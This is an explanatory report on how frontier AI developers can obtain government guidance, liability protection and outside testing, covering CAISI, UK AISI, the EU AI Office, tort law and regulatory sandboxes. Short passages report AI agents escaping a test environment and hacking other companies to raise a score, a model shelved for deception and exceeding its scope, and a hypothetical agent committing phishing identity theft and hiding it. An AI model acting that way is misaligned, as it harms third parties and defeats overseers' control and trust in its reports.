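# Government guidance, liability protection and outside testing for frontier AI developers

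## What a government can offer a developer before a release

After training an AI model, a company makes a deployment decision: whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Deployment includes use inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, counts a model as deployed once anyone, staff or customer, can put it to economically relevant use. For most software, deployment is a commercial decision, but governments have begun to take an interest when the company is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Such a company may want advice from a government on what officials expect, protection from lawsuits if the model later does harm, or an independent check of its safety claims.

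The stakes of a release decision are high partly because much of the harm from a bad one would fall on people who had no say in it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could reportedly find thousands of flaws across the major operating systems on its own. Anthropic kept the model from the public for fear of attacks exploiting such flaws, which could harm a hospital that runs one of those systems even if it isn't an Anthropic customer. The current US state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

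Some releases are also impossible to take back. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though that won't restore records that attackers have already destroyed. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), anyone may have a copy, and the company can't switch those copies off.

A developer is not well placed to judge the risks of a release alone. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which one company pursues capability, speed and market position while also judging when its own product is too risky to ship. Its safety staff may come under pressure to sign off early.

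### Advice, protection and evidence

Guidance is an official statement of what a public body expects or how it will apply the law. It can be general or given to one firm, and the developer receives it before deciding on a release. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, has issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

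A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes legal liability for a party that meets stated conditions. It matters after an accident, when someone who sues usually has to show negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A safe harbour can block that claim, narrow it or make it harder to prove. It does not reduce the loss itself, so if the developer does not pay, the victim, an insurer or the taxpayer does. A legislature normally has to create such a rule, because an agency that only gives advice cannot bind a court in a case between a company and a third party.

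External assurance is evidence that outsiders produce about a developer's safety claims. Some of it comes from red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. In an audit, which is broader, outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard.

A government can give a developer guidance without providing outside testing or liability protection. Suppose a developer called Larkfield is ready to release a model that can break into well-defended company networks with little human help. A public agency has advised that models of this kind should go first to software makers and security firms, so they can repair flaws before criminals get the same tool. Larkfield now knows what officials expect, but nobody outside the company has examined the model, and a hospital that loses its records to a criminal using it can still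 sue Larkfield.

Suppose instead that no such advice exists, but a government laboratory spends two weeks testing the model. Its testers report that the model took over six of ten practice networks and that they got past its safeguards in an afternoon. Larkfield now has better evidence, but it has no official view on whether six in ten is too many and no protection from liability. The report may hurt Larkfield in court, because the hospital's lawyers can use it to show that the company knew of the risk.

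Or suppose a legislature has barred people from suing a developer over criminal misuse if the developer publishes a safety plan and reports incidents within three days. Larkfield publishes a plan and sets up a reporting desk. The law then protects it, even though no one has tested anything and no official has given a view on the release. The hospital cannot sue Larkfield, so it bears its own loss.

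In the version with the laboratory, the government's test does not amount to approval of the release. A test shows how one version of a model behaved under particular conditions in the time the testers had, while an approval is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results also go out of date. Larkfield might change the model or its safeguards a week later, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. British ministers made the same distinction between testing and approval when they set up their own testing body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute would not aim to designate any system as "safe" through its evaluations and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

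A company may have reasons to blur the line between government testing and approval. Official advice, testing or approval becomes regulatory cover when a firm cites it to defend its own decision, and a customer or jury who hears that the government tested a model can easily think the government approved it.

Guidance, liability protection and outside testing can also overlap. Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, which would give the audit some legal value even where no safe harbour exists. A legislature can also link these functions deliberately by making an audit or adherence to guidance a condition of protection. The protection a developer gets then depends on the exact wording of the condition.

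### The bodies and their powers

In the United States the main point of contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit under the new name. CAISI may make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its remit gives it no power to demand a model or block its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a virtue in 2025, when he described a place to go to have a model checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards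 and Innovation*).

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can evaluate capabilities the safeguards might otherwise block.

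ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISI as having a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. A developer that wants a credible public finding therefore has reason to ask whether CAISI would provide one.

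A presidential order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. Formally, neither channel can stop a release. Other parts of the government have stronger tools. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how federal action that same month took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days.

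The British counterpart, founded as the AI Safety Institute and now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has much more money. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its legal position is as weak as CAISI's. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill.

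Britain is now debating whether that should change. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of statutory access to models, a power to stop, and safeguards for irreversible release. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. The reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and a British rule made alone might cut Britain off from the technology.

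The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies backed by a statute. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these demands with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers do not need a licence or the Commission's consent before releasing a model, and the Commission's power to remove a model from the European market does not allow it to certify one as safe.

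Private evaluators and auditors make up the rest of the field. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research measures what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would look at the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Their access depends on their contracts with developers, who can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that draws on non-public information. Some laws are beginning to create demand for outside evaluation. CSIS reports that Illinois requires frontier developers to use third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used it. A private auditor can refuse to endorse a developer's claim but has no power to block a release.

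Testing can be useful even when the government's legal powers are weak. Brundage and colleagues record cases in which UK AISI and CAISI found problems before release and developers then fixed them. But those developers chose to hand over their models and act on the results, so the cases are poor evidence about a company that would prefer not to do either.

### Karnofsky's imagined agency

Writers on AI safety were working on this relationship before CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office existed. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) defines the deployment problem as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own. Holden Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, at the time. He uses "nearcast" to mean answering such questions on the assumption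 that the key events happen in a world much like today's.

One of the essay's two main characters is Magma, an AI company with good reason to think that within a year it can develop transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. If it deploys too early, its system may be misaligned, pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. But if Magma waits, a less careful company may deploy first, so an outside body that only ever advised delay would not solve Magma's problem.

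The other character is IAIA, a hypothetical international agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks the most advanced projects and acts against dangerous ones. Before any system is both transformative and reliably aligned, Karnofsky has IAIA monitor companies, press them to adopt good security, and spread knowledge that lowers everyone's risk. Once Magma has a system it can trust, Magma and IAIA use it to protect the world against less careful developers. If that fails, IAIA may urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, in the extreme case by military threat. Once the danger of misaligned AI is low, human misuse becomes the main concern.

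IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. As a nonprofit, it would monitor companies only with their permission, much as CAISI and UK AISI do now. With legal backing, it would be more like the EU AI Office. In either form, its central tool would be "informal legitimacy", according to a footnote in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. It would have attracted the best people, and governments would follow its well-argued recommendations by default. Karnofsky deliberately doesn't give it a fixed formula for which events trigger which actions.

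Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both mean well, act well, and see each other that way. He concedes that with less trust Magma might be wary of approaching the agency, and the agency might turn against Magma, but he does not analyse that case. He wants sensitive information to go to "cautious" companies but does not say which would qualify. IAIA's stated goals are monitoring, good safety and information-sharing practices, and the spread of useful knowledge, none of which amounts to a safe harbour. He suggests in passing that suppliers of computing power might favour companies that IAIA endorses. An endorsement would then be worth money, and a company less scrupulous than Magma would have a reason to seek one whatever the state of its model.

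A few months later, Karnofsky was more guarded when he wrote about real governments. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), he says he is nervous about most of the ways they might get involved. He argues that governments are "stickier" than companies and find it harder to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also worries that they will care more about beating other countries to powerful AI than about a danger that all countries share. CAISI's current remit partly supports this worry, since it includes ensuring US "dominance" of international standards as well as testing for dangerous capabilities.

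Karnofsky's suggestions were modest. He advised governments to avoid premature action, hire and train people who understand the risks, gather intelligence on AI capabilities abroad, build relationships with the leading developers so that a crisis would go more smoothly, and keep their options open for later monitoring and regulation. UK AISI comes close to following this advice, since it has technical staff, working ties to the labs and no binding powers. Karnofsky did not say how to tell when a government has learned enough to stop keeping its options open, and the argument between Reynolds and the Commons committee is largely about whether that point has come.

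## Deciding whether to ask the government at all

A developer that never contacts a government can still be held liable in court. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, applies to AI companies even where no AI statute exists. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model can break into company networks, could owe it to a hospital that has never been its customer.

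### Liability without any protection

To win a negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that Larkfield owed it a duty, that Larkfield breached the duty, that the breach caused the attack, and that the hospital suffered damage. Damage would be easy to show, but breach would be harder because judges tend to define reasonable care narrowly. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system.

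Van der Merwe and colleagues take the somewhat broader view that a company could plausibly be liable for releasing a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or giving it reasonably effective safeguards. Both views are predictions, since courts had decided almost no cases about general-purpose frontier models when either was written. In the meantime, other companies' practices matter because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every other frontier developer runs a test that Larkfield skipped, the hospital's lawyers could cite the omission as evidence against Larkfield.

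Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A hospital that finds its records encrypted may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which company's. Even if it does, it must show that better care by Larkfield would have prevented the attack, which is difficult if the criminal could have used a rival's model instead. Larkfield will also argue that the criminal caused the harm.

American courts now tend to accept that last argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. Frontier developers publish warnings about misuse, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Each state has its own tort law, so Larkfield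 might win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

Sometimes no human intends the harm. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and hides what it has done. The user is blameless. The victims can recover damages from the developer only if they can name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer liable in such a case.

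Claimants can also sue under product liability law, which covers defective products. In some states it comes close to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took due care. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product when it was not part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app. Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives, but they are reluctant to extend it to new activities.

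Following official rules helps a developer in court but does not settle the case. The usual statement of the American rule is section 4(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A court deciding whether a product was defective may consider its compliance with a safety statute or regulation, but can still find it defective. Under section 4(a), a product that violates such a rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. In negligence cases too, courts typically treat compliance as "necessary, but not sufficient", in the words of van der Merwe and colleagues.

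The compliance defence, the argument that a firm should not be liable if it met official requirements, is therefore weak unless a legislature strengthens it, as the Illinois bill SB 3444 would. Following voluntary advice from CAISI is a weaker defence still, because the advice is neither a statute nor a regulation. Larkfield could tell a jury that it followed the advice, but the hospital could reply that the advice was out of date or dealt with a different risk.

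### Lawsuits and insurance

Most current lawsuits, unlike the hospital's, are about chatbots that allegedly hurt the people using them or helped those users hurt others. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in eight state courts, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states are using a consumer protection strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. Florida had sued in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. Because such claims depend partly on what a company told the public, a developer that advertises a government test as proof of safety may increase its liability.

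Some plaintiffs also want courts to restrict development. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

On November 12 four nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They allege that the companies are violating California's laws against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They cite incidents in which models escaped testing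 environments, along with warnings by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation.

Halting an industry's research on those grounds would be a big step for a judge. But the suit shows that a safe harbour blocking only claims for compensation would leave a developer open to a court order against its next model.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. These clauses matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI. A frontier developer negotiates its own cover, usually in private, so the clauses are only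 indirect evidence of the cover it can buy.

### Reasons to ask

Uncertainty about legal duties is the most obvious reason to approach a government. When the NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, collected comments on AI accountability, Google DeepMind urged policymakers to clarify who is liable for misuse. Anthropic warned that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). An agency can clear up some of this uncertainty by explaining how it reads a statute it enforces, as the EU AI Office can for the AI Act. But it can't tell a developer how a jury in Ohio will judge whether the developer was careful enough, and Larkfield's largest liabilities may depend on juries.

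Some losses are too big to insure. A developer might reasonably worry that one attack could bankrupt it, though bankruptcy also limits what it can lose. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a court cannot extract more than a company has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives no extra reason to prevent harm beyond that point. Victims already bear the losses a company can't cover, and a safe harbour would leave them bearing more. A public compensation fund might help them, but advice or testing wouldn't. An insurer may refuse cover because a risk is too new to price, so a refusal doesn't prove that a release is reckless.

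Competition is a stronger reason. If Larkfield delays its release by three months to let hospitals repair their systems, a rival may take its customers and release a similar model anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, in which all the companies might prefer to slow down together but each loses by slowing down alone. Companies that agree among themselves to delay may also violate antitrust law, a concern that Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, has raised. A government could solve this by setting the same terms for everyone. Private advice to Larkfield would not, because its rivals could still release their models.

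Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency might know that a criminal group is preparing attacks on hospitals, or that a foreign state is trying to steal Larkfield's weights. Either fact could justify a later release, a smaller group of first users or better security. This is probably the best reason for a single company to ask, because the information is useful even if the agency has no power over anyone. However, Larkfield would need staff with security clearances to receive this information, and it may have to act on a warning without seeing the evidence behind it.

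Finally, a company may doubt that it should make such choices alone. The hospital has no say in Larkfield's release. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI has argued that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of AI progress. Asking an agency in private is a poor substitute, because a few officials would hear the company's account and the hospital would still have no say. Wolfe's first recommendation, which Larkfield could follow without asking anyone, was that companies disclose more about how they train and use frontier models, because the public can't make decisions about things it doesn't know.

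### Reasons to stay away

Asking can take up to 30 days under the June 2026 presidential order. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI employee, expects new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse every couple of weeks, so a month may be long enough for a competitor to overtake Larkfield. The delay may prevent attacks if software makers can use it to fix the flaws that the model finds, but nobody benefits if the model merely waits in a queue.

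Sharing a model also creates another place from which it can leak. Government testers often receive versions with fewer safeguards, which would be more useful to a thief than the public product. Larkfield could limit the risk by letting testers query the model on its own servers, which exposes much less than handing over the weights.

Political demands are harder to guard against. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company would not let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about military use and is not evidence that safety testers make such demands. But a company that relies on a government for legal protection has more to lose by refusing that government's other demands.

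Lawyers may worry most about creating a written record. If Larkfield tells CAISI in a letter that the model might help criminals attack hospitals, plaintiffs could later use the letter, like a bad test report, as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. The nonprofits' suit shows how readily plaintiffs use executives' own warnings.

This is a good reason to write carefully, but a poor reason to stay silent. Larkfield's own test results will exist whether or not it contacts CAISI, and American courts can usually make a company hand over internal documents. Experts have warned publicly about misuse, so claiming ignorance is unlikely to be much of a defence. The record can also help Larkfield if it described the risk honestly, received advice and acted on it, because the letter is then evidence of care. The record is most damaging if Larkfield learned of a serious problem and released the model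 unchanged.

### What developers have requested

In March 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House a set of proposals for its AI Action Plan. He wanted a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, with the Commerce Department providing a single "front door". Companies would share information about risks and capabilities, and the government would offer classified intelligence about threats and testing on secure premises. Lehane also asked for strong protection of any information companies shared, an easier path to government contracts, and relief from proposed state AI bills, of which he counted 781.

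Participating companies would also receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that it would require an act of Congress. He told reporters that the protection was part of the incentive to participate, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). TechTarget reported that Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier AI.

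OpenAI's proposal mixed requests that could improve a release decision with one that would mainly protect the company. Classified intelligence about an attack might persuade a company to delay a release. The liability protection, as Lehane described it, depended on taking part. He did not make it conditional on good test results or on fixing whatever the tests found, so a company could have kept its protection even after an alarming report.

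Lehane made a similar request to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he recommended that the state treat frontier developers as compliant with its rules once they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and already had an agreement with CAISI.

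This argument is partly sound, because repeating the same test for several governments wastes effort and a state can't easily run tests that require classified information. But signing an agreement is different from passing a test. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements by signing an agreement with a body that cannot enforce it. The newsletter *The Safe Harbor Trap* called the letter an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the regime that suited it best. However, Lehane was asking only for relief from state regulation, and his proposal would not have stopped an injured person from suing for negligence.

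By the summer of 2026 some developers were instead asking for more regulation. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August the company asked California for more regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

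A week after the disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text, which then had 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier development.

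The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow everyone at once, which no company can create for itself. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for liability protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei, who later proposed legislation of his own. One weakness of the letter was that nobody who signed it promised to delay a model or give up anything else in the meantime. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, complained that it also understated the danger.

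### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can hold back a model because of its own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it took during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

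Under the arrangement that Lehane proposed to the White House for OpenAI in 2025, a company could keep its legal protection whatever the tests found. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, bad results stopped a product that OpenAI had been planning to sell within weeks, so the company was evidently able to wait despite competitive pressure.

This case does not show that developers can manage without outsiders. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. Outsiders learned about one case in which the company said no, but they could not tell how many models had barely passed or whether the standard was high enough. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Its agents had hacked other companies in July, and in September, the same month as its decision, Florida asked a court to restrict its development of new models. A company under less scrutiny might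 have made a different choice with the same test results.

### Could the answer change the decision?

Before contacting an agency, a developer can write down what it will do if it gets no reply and which replies would change that plan. Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to release its model to the public in March. Its managers agree that if the government knows of criminals preparing to use such a model against hospitals, they will give it only to security firms until June. They also agree that if government testers get past the safeguards within a day, they will not release it until they have fixed the problem. Larkfield has good reason to ask because the answers could change what it does.

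Now suppose Larkfield has announced the date, signed contracts with customers and decided to go ahead whatever the testers find. Its lawyers still want a meeting with CAISI so they can mention it in court. The findings won't change the release, so Larkfield is only looking for regulatory cover. The government would be spending its testers' time on the company's legal defence. It should decline or insist that Larkfield first agree to act on the results.

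Requests for liability protection need a stricter version of the test. A safe harbour can change a decision by leading a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. That may be good if fear of lawsuits was blocking a useful and reasonably safe product, but it may also mean the company goes ahead because someone else will bear the loss. An official considering such a request should therefore ask the developer which test results would make it delay, restrict or cancel the release. If the developer can't name any, the protection would cover a decision it has already made.

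## Getting official guidance before a decision

A developer that wants official guidance must choose which kind to seek. Guidance ranges from a public document to a letter in which an agency says it does not intend to act against one firm's plan. The stronger forms usually take longer and require the firm to disclose more. Even the strongest form covers only what officials might do, so it doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

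| Form | Who answers | How long it takes | Is the answer public? | Whom it binds | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Nobody; the firm reads it | No wait | Yes | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | The charge that the firm ignored normal practice |
| Informal consultation | Agency staff | Days to months | Rarely | Nobody | Mistakes that the agency's knowledge can prevent |
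| Meeting with written feedback (US medical devices) | The staff who will later review the product | About 70 to 75 days | Usually not | Nobody strictly, though the agency tries to stand by it | Running a study that the agency will later reject |
| EU code of practice | The EU AI Office | Continuing contact | The code is; most reports under it are not | Firms that sign | Doubt about how to show compliance |
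| EU sandbox | A national authority | As the trial plan sets out | Only if both sides agree | The firm, and the authorities on fines | Fines, but not damages |
| No-action or business review letter | An enforcement agency | Often months | Usually | No court and no other agency | Action by the agency that wrote it |

### From published standards to written feedback

A published standard is the cheapest guidance and often the best place to start. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them. A developer that lacks one of these would struggle to explain why. But general documents rarely settle whether to release a particular model. The imaginary developer Larkfield would learn from them that it should assess the risk of cyberattacks, but not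 how much risk makes a model too dangerous to sell.

Larkfield could call an official for that. Informal consultation is quick, and staff may share things they would not put in a public document. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training, the level at which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also encourage developers of such models to talk to the AI Office during training. But a conversation may leave no agreed record, and the next official may take a different view.

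The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device manufacturers early feedback through a process called a pre-submission. Before running an important study, a manufacturer can send the FDA a description of the device, the study plan and a list of questions. The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days and hold any meeting by about day 75. The manufacturer drafts the minutes and the FDA corrects them, so both sides have the same account of the meeting.

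The FDA says it intends to stand by its feedback unless later evidence undermines it or a new safety problem emerges. That is valuable because the same agency will later decide whether the device can go on sale. The feedback isn't approval, though, and FDA staff don't review finished results at this stage. CAISI doesn't decide whether a model can be released, so Larkfield couldn't use CAISI's view of its test plan to predict a later ruling. The EU AI Office is better placed to copy the FDA because it enforces the rules it would be explaining.

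### Signing the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it leaves the methods open. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to supply those methods, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out in advance which risks it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The EU covers a wider range of risks than American state laws do, including, as CSIS notes, societal harms such as large-scale manipulation.

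Signing the code is voluntary. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let a developer rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until an official European standard replaces the code. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has the same duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other developers may receive more requests for information. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

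Signing the code brings only a limited legal benefit. If a developer follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. Adherence to the code creates no such presumption and, according to its drafters, is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs and then ignores its commitments gains little. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

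The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Signatories can still rely on the code, but it is still not a defence against damages. A French court hearing a hospital's claim could treat the code as evidence of good practice and still find the developer liable.

### Supervised trials and Article 57(12)

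A regulatory sandbox is a trial that a firm runs under an authority's supervision, usually before a product goes on sale. The two sides agree on a plan covering what the firm will test, for how long and under what conditions. The authority gives guidance during the trial and can halt it if serious risks emerge that the firm can't reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report, which the firm can use to help show compliance.

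Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, the authorities will not fine the firm for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If officials responsible for another law, such as data protection law, were actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance, the firm avoids fines under that law too. But it remains liable for any damage the trial causes to third parties.

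Suppose Larkfield builds a tool on its model that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The authority advises that a nurse should check every patient the tool ranks as low priority, and Larkfield arranges this. If officials later conclude that the tool still breached the Act's accuracy rules, Larkfield pays no fine. But if a patient died because the tool ranked a heart attack as minor, the family can still sue, and the nurse's checks are only evidence that Larkfield took care. If Larkfield had dropped the checks to save money, it would also have lost its protection from fines.

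This bargain is sensible because Larkfield can show a regulator its problems without inviting a penalty, and without leaving the patient's family worse off. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also improves the family's position. For products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, it treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI tool doesn't have to prove negligence.

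The sandbox is less useful for releasing a frontier model itself. Sandboxes deal with AI systems, such as the emergency tool, while the Commission enforces the separate duties on general-purpose models. So a national sandbox would probably not protect Larkfield from a Commission fine over the underlying model.

The Digital Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year after the original deadline. It also provided for an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It kept the protection from fines, but Article 57(12), as enacted in 2024, refers to guidance from a *national* authority. A developer that joins the AI Office's sandbox should get written confirmation that the protection applies there too.

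### Letters in which an agency says it will not act

In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell a firm that they would not recommend enforcement against its plan if the facts are as the firm describes them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has issued such letters for decades and publishes them, so other firms can learn from the answers. The letters give only the staff's position and do not bind the agency's commissioners or a court. A firm that departs from the facts in its request can't rely on the reply.

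An agency can make this promise only about a law it enforces. CAISI enforces none, so a no-action letter from CAISI about Larkfield's release would mean very little. California's attorney general enforces that state's frontier AI law and could give more useful guidance on it.

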